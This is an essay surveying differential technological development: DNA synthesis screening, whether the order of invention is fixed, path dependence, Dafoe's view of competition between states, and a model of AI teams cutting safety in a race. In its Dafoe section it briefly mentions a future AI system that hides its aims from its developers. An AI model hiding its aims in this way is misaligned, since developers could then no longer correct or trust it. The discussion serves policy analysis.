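Software that screens orders for synthetic nucleic acids has traditionally compared each order with a list of known pathogen sequences and flagged matches, so it can miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) describes a growing consensus among biosecurity specialists that cheaper synthesis, laboratory automation and computational design have undermined the assumptions behind list-based controls. Techniques that once required an elite laboratory are now spreading through commercial services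 and universities.

Sandberg therefore wants research into screening that goes beyond lists, for instance by predicting what a sequence would do. He also expects benchtop synthesisers to need new safeguards, because these machines let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without sending each order to a company. In the worked example's terms, the danger arrives when both these machines and the software to design harmful sequences are widely available, and the protection arrives when screening can cope with them. Funders can shorten the gap by paying for better screening now, and regulators can do so by delaying unscreened machines.

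### Recognising danger early

DNA synthesis is a convenient case because people already know what to worry about. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described why they often don't know this about other technologies. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits have grown up around it and made it hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes Collingridge's dilemma as a contradiction between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar doubt about differential development, asking how anyone could rank technologies by risk years or decades before they exist.

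Even specialists with strong reason to be careful have badly misjudged the military value of research. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in his results and let him publish them, and American engineers used a translation to help design the stealth bomber.

Differential technological development is often difficult because people disagree about what counts as protection. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. Many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, even though it looks defensive. A country that could block most of a retaliatory strike would have less reason not to strike first, and its rival might panic. People disagree about geoengineering in the same way. Some see it as a defence against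 climate change, and others see it as a way to disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) among the technologies to promote early, because it could help people defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how much such classifications depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. Nanotechnology was a prominent worry in 2002, as AI is now. Nielsen himself has come to think that superintelligence might be essential for protection.

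Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable in general but possible in some circumstances. People can anticipate a danger when it follows from the feature that defines the technology. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Cryptography may be the clearest success. Researchers worked out that large quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, and they are developing replacements before such computers exist.

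Collingridge's dilemma is therefore an objection to proposing a complete schedule of future inventions, but not to acting on a danger that people can already describe. It also applies to bans, since a government has to identify a dangerous technology before banning it. Nielsen advises continually reassessing what counts as protective, using independent evaluators with different backgrounds. That seems sensible given the missile shield, where a mistake would have caused harm beyond the wasted money.

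### When protection speeds up the danger

Even when people agree on which technology is protective, work on it may bring the danger closer. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, often study and improve the same models that companies are trying to make more capable. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some of this work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. AI companies often say they must build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees that this is true for alignment as researchers usually define it, but he thinks the same work is likely to lead to other highly capable systems that nobody has aligned.

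The worked example shows when such research is still worthwhile. Suppose a safety programme brings the protection forward by five years, from year 20 to year 15, but also brings the danger forward by four, from year 10 to year 6. The gap shrinks only from ten years to nine, and the total risk falls only from 18 to 17 per cent. If the programme instead brought the danger forward by seven years, to year 3, the gap would grow to twelve years and the risk would rise to about 22 per cent. The value of the work depends on how much it advances protection relative to danger, so showing that a project makes systems safer is not enough.

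Sometimes researchers can develop a defence only by studying the finished technology. Delaying the technology by a decade then delays the defence by a decade too, and the gap between them stays the same.

But the degree of entanglement varies widely. Better ventilation protects people from airborne viruses, including ones nobody has designed yet, and doesn't help anyone design one. Sandberg recommends protections like this, which act directly on the problem, have effects that people can assess without much dispute, and build on an existing technical core. He thinks the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are indirect and mixed. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the case for applying it to AI is very clear. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so by his criteria it should be one of the hardest cases.

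### Is reordering easier than a ban?

Cremer and Kemp have doubts about reordering, which would mean adjusting the speed of many interlinked technologies. Their doubts are largely justified for the part of reordering that involves slowing technologies down. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that has just built an "assembler", a machine able to construct objects atom by atom, at a time when destructive self-copying robots are much easier to make than defences against them. He wanted countries to limit the use of assemblers, rather than ban them, until the defences were ready. This would require thorough monitoring, and he thought other countries would have to use or threaten force if one refused to join. A delay on those terms would need as much control as a ban, though for a shorter time.

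The conditions that make bans fail also tend to make delays fail. Sandberg finds that bans usually fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, likewise accept that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinated ones lead the field.

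Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, without any law against them, by raising the cost of development. If he is right, commercial potential depends partly on public attitudes and is a poor guide to what people can prevent. The comparison with locks is weaker where one breach could end civilisation, which was Bostrom's main worry, though even there a ban could delay the breach.

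Speeding up a protective technology, unlike holding back a dangerous one, does not need universal agreement. If ten governments could each build a dangerous technology, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Sandberg connects this result with the "unilateralist's curse": among many well-meaning people who can each act alone, one is likely to misjudge the risk and go ahead. The same freedom to act alone is an advantage when the technology is protective. If ten funders could each pay for it, and each independently has only a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

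This has already happened on a small scale. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology after Buterin's essay appeared. The incubator did not need a treaty, or even the agreement of other investors. Funding new research also tends to meet less resistance than cutting existing research.

One funder can pay for an invention, but other people still have to use it. Improved DNA screening won't stop an attacker who can find a supplier that doesn't screen, so nearly every supplier has to take part. Other protections work with partial adoption. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because widespread air filtering has slowed it and 60 per cent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home. The advantage over a ban is clearest for protections that still work when many people ignore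 them.

### Whether markets reward protection

If companies earned more from safer technologies, much of this reordering would happen without anyone planning it. Nielsen thinks markets do reward safety when customers bear the harm immediately and can see what caused it. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Nielsen calls this feedback from harm to improvement a "safety loop".

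The loop works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or spreads thinly over many people. In refrigerators, for example, it helped chlorofluorocarbons replace ammonia, which could poison the owner's household, but it did not protect the ozone layer, because no customer had a personal reason to refuse a refrigerator for damaging it. Existential risks have most of these features. Airlines could also learn from the Comet crashes because airlines and passengers still existed afterwards, whereas an existential catastrophe may leave no one to learn from it.

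Nielsen therefore redefines the alignment problem as how to get a liberal society to give strong priority to differential technological development while keeping its liberal values. He considered asking for absolute priority, but feared that this would produce a culture so devoted to safety that it harmed itself in the long run. He mentions taxes on risk, one of several economic tools for redirecting research, but observes that many successes so far came from purpose-built institutions outside the market. Protective technologies that anyone may copy are often hard to sell, so Buterin similarly wants better ways to fund them as public goods.

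Nielsen also speculates that the change is under way. Economists have found that productivity has grown more slowly since about 1970, and he suggests that one cause may be the rise of regulators and safety norms, which make it harder to introduce something like leaded petrol or asbestos. Others have different explanations. Robert Gordon, for example, argues that the most important inventions, such as the internal combustion engine, could happen only once. Even if Nielsen is right, a general slowdown does not necessarily make technologies arrive in a safer order. Rules that delay every new drug also delay vaccines, and in the worked example an equal delay achieves nothing unless institutions improve in the meantime.

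### Choices beyond the order of arrival

Differential development has little to offer when no protection against a danger is possible, because the gap between the dangerous technology and its protection never closes. A yearly risk of 2 per cent becomes a total risk of 87 per cent over a century. Society can then only leave the technology unbuilt or lower the yearly risk by political means. The advice to delay the technology still applies, but it includes no reason to end the delay, so society has to decide *whether* to build the technology at all.

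Deciding which technologies should come first also does not settle how fast technology should develop overall. Buterin thought the strongest objection to his first essay was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for defences to catch up however fast people worked on them. He responded by proposing legal liability for harm from AI and, if that was not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He called both measures temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The argument for slowing AI as a whole needs separate premises about what people would do with the extra time.

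Differential technological development only partly addresses the form a technology takes. Safety and substitute technologies are alternative designs, but a design can affect more than the risk of an accident or attack. Nielsen gives the example of brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Some people regard them as protective because they might help humans keep up with advanced AI. Others expect companies or governments to use them to influence people's thoughts. Which group is right may depend on who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether outsiders can inspect the software. Deciding that the interfaces should come before superintelligence doesn't settle any of these questions.

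The biggest choices that differential technological development leaves out are who controls a technology and how they use it. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing surveillance vigorously because it would make regulation easier to enforce, while Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Bostrom also thought that an invention that helps attack and defence equally is an advantage in the hands of "countries we identify as responsible", but most countries would identify themselves as responsible. Buterin requires protective technologies to be decentralised, partly because he thinks a central authority can itself be the source of the danger. Even if a vaccine is developed before the virus, the government that owns it can use it as a weapon by refusing to share it with a rival.

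## Is the order of invention fixed?

Differential technological development works only if people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that they can. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, in which a barrier can delay the water but not change where it ends up.

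The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They would benefit if engineers believed the argument, so it needs careful checking, though it could still be right.

### The case from the technology tree

A technology tree, a term from strategy games, is a diagram of which inventions require which others. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Heilbroner made the same point about the steam-mill. This point shows only that some inventions cannot come early. Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous discovery and the convergence of isolated societies as evidence that they also cannot come very late or fail to come at all.

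In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They infer from chip sales that enough computing power to train such a model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

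Barnett and colleagues give Spain and the Aztecs as an example of convergence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around a central plaza, used currency and the number zero, and lived under monarchs, nobles and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

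Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, had already used both kinds of evidence in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He also argued that measurable trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, hold steady despite attempts to shift them. That evidence is weak, because chip companies treated Moore's law as a target and planned their research to meet it. Kelly's claim was more modest in one respect, since he expected only "abstracted" inventions to recur, such as some kind of electric light but not necessarily Thomas Edison's bulb.

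### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

The argument from simultaneous discovery is about a century old. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway had not become inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

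Robert Merton, another American sociologist, held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones that need special explanation are those only one person made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again independently.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support but leave out one of his conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* many investigators are concentrating on the problem. He thought social needs or developments within the science might draw their attention to it. The technology tree covers only the knowledge and tools. A society can have both and still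 have few people working on a problem, and what researchers work on depends partly on who will fund them.

### How often people rediscover things

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because its compilers did not count the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, someone else would get the result first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where a central database records results before publication, more than one team independently worked out the structure for 2.9 per cent of proteins. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first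 affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Clancy used these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). So without its original discoverer, a typical idea may well go unpublished for decades. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes within twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Ideas that look important are probably closer to the higher rate because more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

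Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, counted only important inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Of about 190 that appeared between 1800 and 1970, he found that more than one person or group had worked on 105, and that 72 had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. The larger figure includes plausible designs that nobody built, and Potter could not always tell whether inventors had copied each other. But his counts may also understate how many inventions someone else would have made without the winner, since many people stop working on a problem once it has been solved.

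Wars offer another test, because they cut scientists off from each other. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when the Iron Curtain fell, and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

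### What rival inventors have in common

Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is necessary. If Bell had lost interest, Gray or someone else would probably have produced a telephone soon afterwards. But the rivals usually all had funding, demand and permission, so simultaneous discovery does not show that invention can happen without them. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Hall and Héroult both needed a strong, steady electric current, which dynamos had only recently made affordable. These inventors worked independently but depended on the same industries and markets. A ban, or a loss of funding across a whole field, would affect all the rivals at once.

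The jet engine, another of the essay's examples, shows how much money can matter. Frank Whittle patented his design in Britain in 1930. The Air Ministry declined to support it, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. Private investors then funded the project, and his engine first ran in April 1937, a month after Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his in Germany. With earlier support, Whittle might have been years ahead. The close timing therefore depended partly on how long British officials ignored his design, even though it makes the jet engine look as if its time had come.

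Simultaneous invention is not evidence that the order of invention is fixed. Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, knew much the same chemistry, so they took the same next step from the same starting point. Finding out whether a whole sequence of inventions would recur requires comparing societies that developed separately.

### Wheels, zero and metal

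*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) disputes the evidence from isolated societies. Its main counterexample is the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on toys but did not use for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one over sixty miles long. Luke Drago co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs and wants companies to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He named the Mechanize position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

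A common explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. This reply is only partly convincing, because Europeans used ox-carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe. A vehicle that a person pushes is evidently not an obvious next step. Barnett and colleagues could also point out that they predicted convergence only among societies with similar problems and resources. But their thesis then depends on local conditions, which makes it harder to claim that each problem has one efficient solution.

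The essay's own examples also count against a fixed order. Barnett and colleagues list metallurgy and the number zero among the things that different societies developed separately. In the Old World, people smelted copper thousands of years before anyone wrote a zero, but the Maya were writing zeros centuries before metalworking reached Mesoamerica. Inca officials kept the accounts of a large empire on knotted cords, whereas the great empires of the Old World generally relied on writing.

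Comparing Spain with the Aztecs also raises a sampling problem. Spain's zero came from India by way of the Arab world. The peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged crops, tools and ideas for thousands of years, so these regions provide far fewer independent cases than they had civilisations. The Aztecs, with their monarch, armies and stone temples, were also among the American societies that most resembled Spain, and choosing cases because they are similar guarantees that they will appear to converge.

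Barnett and colleagues compare technological development to biological evolution, in which octopuses and vertebrates independently developed camera-like eyes. Drago answers that spiders have eight eyes and that many species survive without flying. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that replaying the history of life with even a tiny early change would produce a radically different result. Biologists still disagree about how far he was right, so the comparison can't settle the question for technology.

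### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist might say that the Maya and Incas are poor guides to industrial societies. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, considers this reply in *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series on the contingency of technology. The title refers to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by saying that the exceptions don't really belong to the group.

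Maas goes through five ways to decide which societies were truly technological, and finds problems with all of them:

- *Monumental buildings, roads and armies.* If these define a civilisation, it is circular to argue that all civilisations converged on them.
- *Lasting works of art.* This favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, and lightning eventually burned them down.
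- *Human welfare.* Many oppressive societies were inventive, and a history of technology should include them.
- *Resilience.* Some states with advanced technology fell to rivals without it, and looking only at the survivors distorts the record.
- *Contribution to the industrial revolution.* Historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement mattered most, so they cannot tell which earlier technologies were essential.

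Maas's recommendation to include a wide range of societies and weigh each case on its own terms seems right, and he accepts that recent societies may be more informative. A people without wheeled transport could last for many centuries when none of its neighbours had carts either, but a modern state may learn within months that a rival has something better. The older cases are therefore good evidence that some problems have more than one solution, but weak evidence about how long a country could do without a useful technology today.

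### Could anything disprove the thesis?

Drago also argues that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible. When they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, they limit the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. A defender can then explain any missing technology by saying its advantages were too small or too slow. Bostrom's completion conjecture is hard to refute for much the same reason.

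Drago is right about the essay as it stands, but its defenders could make the thesis testable. They would need to name in advance the technologies that offer overwhelming advantages, and say how long one would have to remain unbuilt before they would admit a mistake. Barnett and colleagues come close for cloning. They argue that its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear, so the single generation since it became feasible is too short a test, but they do not say how long would be enough.

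### Why early events can last

If more than one route is open, early events may determine which one a society takes. An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on early events whose effects are hard to reverse later. The best-known model of path dependence is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because wider use leads to more repair shops, trained workers and further improvements.

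Suppose two designs, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Each buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B. A buyer values the preferred design at 10 and the other at 7, and adds 1 to each design's value for every person already using it.

| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Users of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
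| 3 | A | 11 | 8 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 8 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | A | 14 | 8 | A | 5 and 1 |
| 7 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 6 and 1 |

Designs A and B start with an even chance of winning the market. If the first two buyers happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 75 per cent. Whichever design first gets four users ahead takes the rest of the market, and it takes 16 purchases on average for one to reach that lead. Once A has it, a seventh buyer who prefers B still chooses A, as does everyone who comes later.

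A worse design can also win. If each user of B adds 2 to its value instead of 1, B with 100 users is worth 210 to the people who prefer it, while A with 100 users is worth only 110 to those who prefer A. A still wins the market about 13 per cent of the time, because enough early buyers happen to prefer it. This assumes that buyers do not look ahead and that nobody intervenes. An investor who foresaw how good B would become could pay early buyers to choose it.

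Economists have long argued about whether markets get stuck in this way, usually with the typewriter keyboard as their example. Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), traced the QWERTY layout to the 1870s, when type bars jammed easily. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned whatever the offices had. David believed a layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s was much faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

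Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak may have run them himself. In a 1956 government trial, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed over a hundred hours of practice to regain their old speed. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that people stay with a much worse design when switching would be worthwhile, though they did not deny that history can determine which of several similar designs prevails.

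They seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards, but their main concern was whether markets waste money. Both sides could accept that a different layout might have become standard. Their reason for optimism is also weaker for dangerous technologies, because buyers have less reason to abandon a design when most of the harm falls on other people, as with Nielsen's refrigerators.

The historian Thomas Hughes studied the same problem in large systems such as electricity networks. He thought that as a young system grows, it gains influence over society and becomes harder for society to change. He called this growing resistance to change "technological momentum". One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. After the war it wanted to keep its specialists and equipment busy, so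 it moved on to methanol and then to petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable. In December 1933 I.G. Farben, the firm that BASF had by then joined, agreed a guaranteed price for the petrol with the Nazi government. The company's earlier investments made that agreement attractive, though nothing in chemistry required it.

Available hardware has similarly shaped AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. The networks became dominant only around 2012, after researchers began training them on graphics chips that companies had developed largely for video games. In 2012 Google used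 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Maas notes that this was not really a permanent lock-in. Unsuitable hardware only delayed neural networks, for perhaps two decades.

### Capabilities, designs and dates

Clancy weighs contingency against convergence in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. New technologies often combine existing ones, and there are soon too many possible combinations to try them all. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Inventors have explored these combinations haphazardly, and designs with an early lead tend to keep it. In favor of convergence, only a small share of the combinations may be useful, people can discover the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. Clancy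 concludes that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually.

The Mechanize thesis is therefore most plausible for broad capabilities. A society will probably get electric light if it wants it, continues research and can pay for the work, whoever its inventors are. The evidence does not cover capabilities that society is trying to prevent, because hardly anyone tried to stop Hall, Bell or Edison. The thesis is much less plausible for particular designs, which can depend on a few early buyers or on which chips are available. The order of invention is fixed where one technology requires another, but otherwise it has varied.

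People can also influence when a technology is invented, as Barnett and colleagues partly concede when they accept that delay may be possible. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) uses the history of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges. If Fermi's group had recognised fission in 1934, governments, including Hitler's, would have had about five years of peace to work on a bomb.

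## How competition between states and firms constrains choice

Even if people can change the order of invention, a society may have little choice about which inventions it uses, because its rivals are choosing too. Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition selects for societies that adopt advantageous technologies, and so limits the choices any society can sustain. He called this theory military-economic adaptationism.

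### How one society's choice spreads to others

Dafoe starts from the fact that societies differ in how they respond to a new technology. Some use it, while others ignore or forbid it. If it makes its users richer or stronger in war, they gain resources that the others lack. A society that abstained can then adopt the technology, lose a war to its users, or decline as money and influence move elsewhere. In each case the technology ends up in general use, though nobody chose that outcome for the world as a whole.

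The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled replying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

A technology can spread this way without making people better off. Dafoe mentions evidence that farming worsened the typical person's health and welfare for thousands of years. It spread anyway, presumably because farming can feed more people, and therefore more soldiers, from the same land than hunting and gathering can.

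Leaders often adopt a technology without waiting for a rival to defeat them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and compares the leaders to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Competition can therefore shape decisions during long periods of peace, but leaders may also respond to a threat they have only imagined.

How long a society can abstain from a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that raises its annual growth rate by one percentage point. After about 70 years, the other country's economy will be half the size of its rival's. If the advantage is ten percentage points, that takes about seven years.

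### Where competition leaves room for choice

Dafoe thinks that determinism describes large scales and long periods better than it describes single decisions. Researchers who study one workshop or one machine, as Pinch and Bijker did, find arguments, accidents and rejected designs that might have succeeded. Researchers who study centuries find regularities, such as people using more energy and travelling faster. Dafoe imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. Both sides are partly right, but the colleague needs a mechanism to explain the pattern. Dafoe's mechanism for the long-run patterns in technology is competition.

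He pictures nested levels of selection. People make decisions within a culture, the culture has to survive military and economic competition, and the whole society has to survive in its environment. A society can therefore win its wars and still destroy the conditions it depends on. This matters for existential risk because competition favors technologies that help their users against rivals, even if those technologies endanger everyone.

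Dafoe acknowledges that military competition is also weaker than it used to be. Fear of a French invasion, for example, does not shape British housing policy. But he thinks that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics, and that a crisis can end an arrangement people had preferred. His example, from Thomas Hughes, is British electricity supply, which local authorities and companies long provided through many small systems. Parliament authorised a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed how costly these systems were, though Dafoe mistakenly dates the change to the Second World War.

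Firms face the same pressure, but governments can relieve it more easily. A carmaker that fits expensive safety equipment may lose customers to one that does not. If the law requires the equipment in every car, no carmaker is at a disadvantage for fitting it. No authority above states can impose such a rule on them, so competition between firms limits a society's choices most when the firms are in different countries.

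Dafoe concludes that people who want to influence AI should work where competition won't undo their efforts. Companies already have a reason to make AI systems follow instructions, since customers won't pay for ones that don't. He suggests that without researchers motivated by safety, the main methods for doing this might have arrived perhaps two years later. Extra effort may achieve more on problems that don't yet hurt any product, such as a future system that hides its aims from its developers. He also thinks that individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which is partly why he left academia to advise the leaders of Google DeepMind. His conclusion suits his position at one of the competing companies, but it is also consistent with his view that single decisions are less determined than long-run trends.

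### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately given up a useful technology. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars that followed. In Dafoe's account, the shoguns then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This protected a social order with the samurai at the top.

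The arrangement lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships, some of them steam-powered, to demand that Japan open to trade. He said he would come back with more ships, and he did so in 1854. The shogunate fell within fifteen years. The government that replaced it imported Western industry and weapons so quickly that Japan defeated Russia in a war in 1905.

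Dafoe overstates the extent to which the Japanese gave up guns. The shoguns restricted making and owning them, but villagers kept many to frighten animals away from crops, and samurai schools went on teaching gunnery. However, the guns largely stopped improving. When Perry arrived, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned around 1700.

The corrected history still fits the theory. The Tokugawa had ended the civil wars and the sea kept foreign armies away, so for a long time no rival took advantage of Japan falling behind. A kingdom on the Asian steppe could hardly have done the same. Once a stronger power could reach Japan, the Japanese government had to change course or risk losing the country's independence.

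Japan still held back for two hundred years, twice the period covered by Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and people could do a great deal with even a quarter of that time. It also held back alone, and the pressure came from countries that had not. If all the strongest states had agreed to the same limits, none would have had a better-armed fleet to send. The case is good evidence that one country cannot abstain forever among stronger rivals, but weak evidence about what those rivals could do together.

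### Steam and water power

Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition between largely rational actors explains which powerful technologies people build. They point to early industrial Britain, where water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Mill owners still switched to steam because they could put an engine in a town with a large and desperate population. A water mill had to be beside a suitable river, often far from workers.

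The change from water to steam is a strong objection to the idea that the technically better machine wins, but a weaker one to Dafoe's theory, which concerns advantage over competitors. An owner who could hire cheaply and replace strikers had such an advantage even if the steam engine was the worse machine, so the change looks like a case of economic selection.

But the case shows that people partly decide what counts as an advantage. Andreas Malm, whose history of steam power Cremer and Kemp cite, adds that laws limiting the working day hurt water mills, because their owners had used long shifts to make up for days when the river was low. Water power might have stayed competitive for longer under different rules on labour or the sharing of rivers. A government that can't remove competition may still be able to change which technology wins.

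### A race in which safety costs time

Competition can also affect how carefully people build a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

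A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing only its own choice.

Consider *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

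*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A larger *µ* increases it, because skill then matters more than taking risks and there is less to gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

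| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

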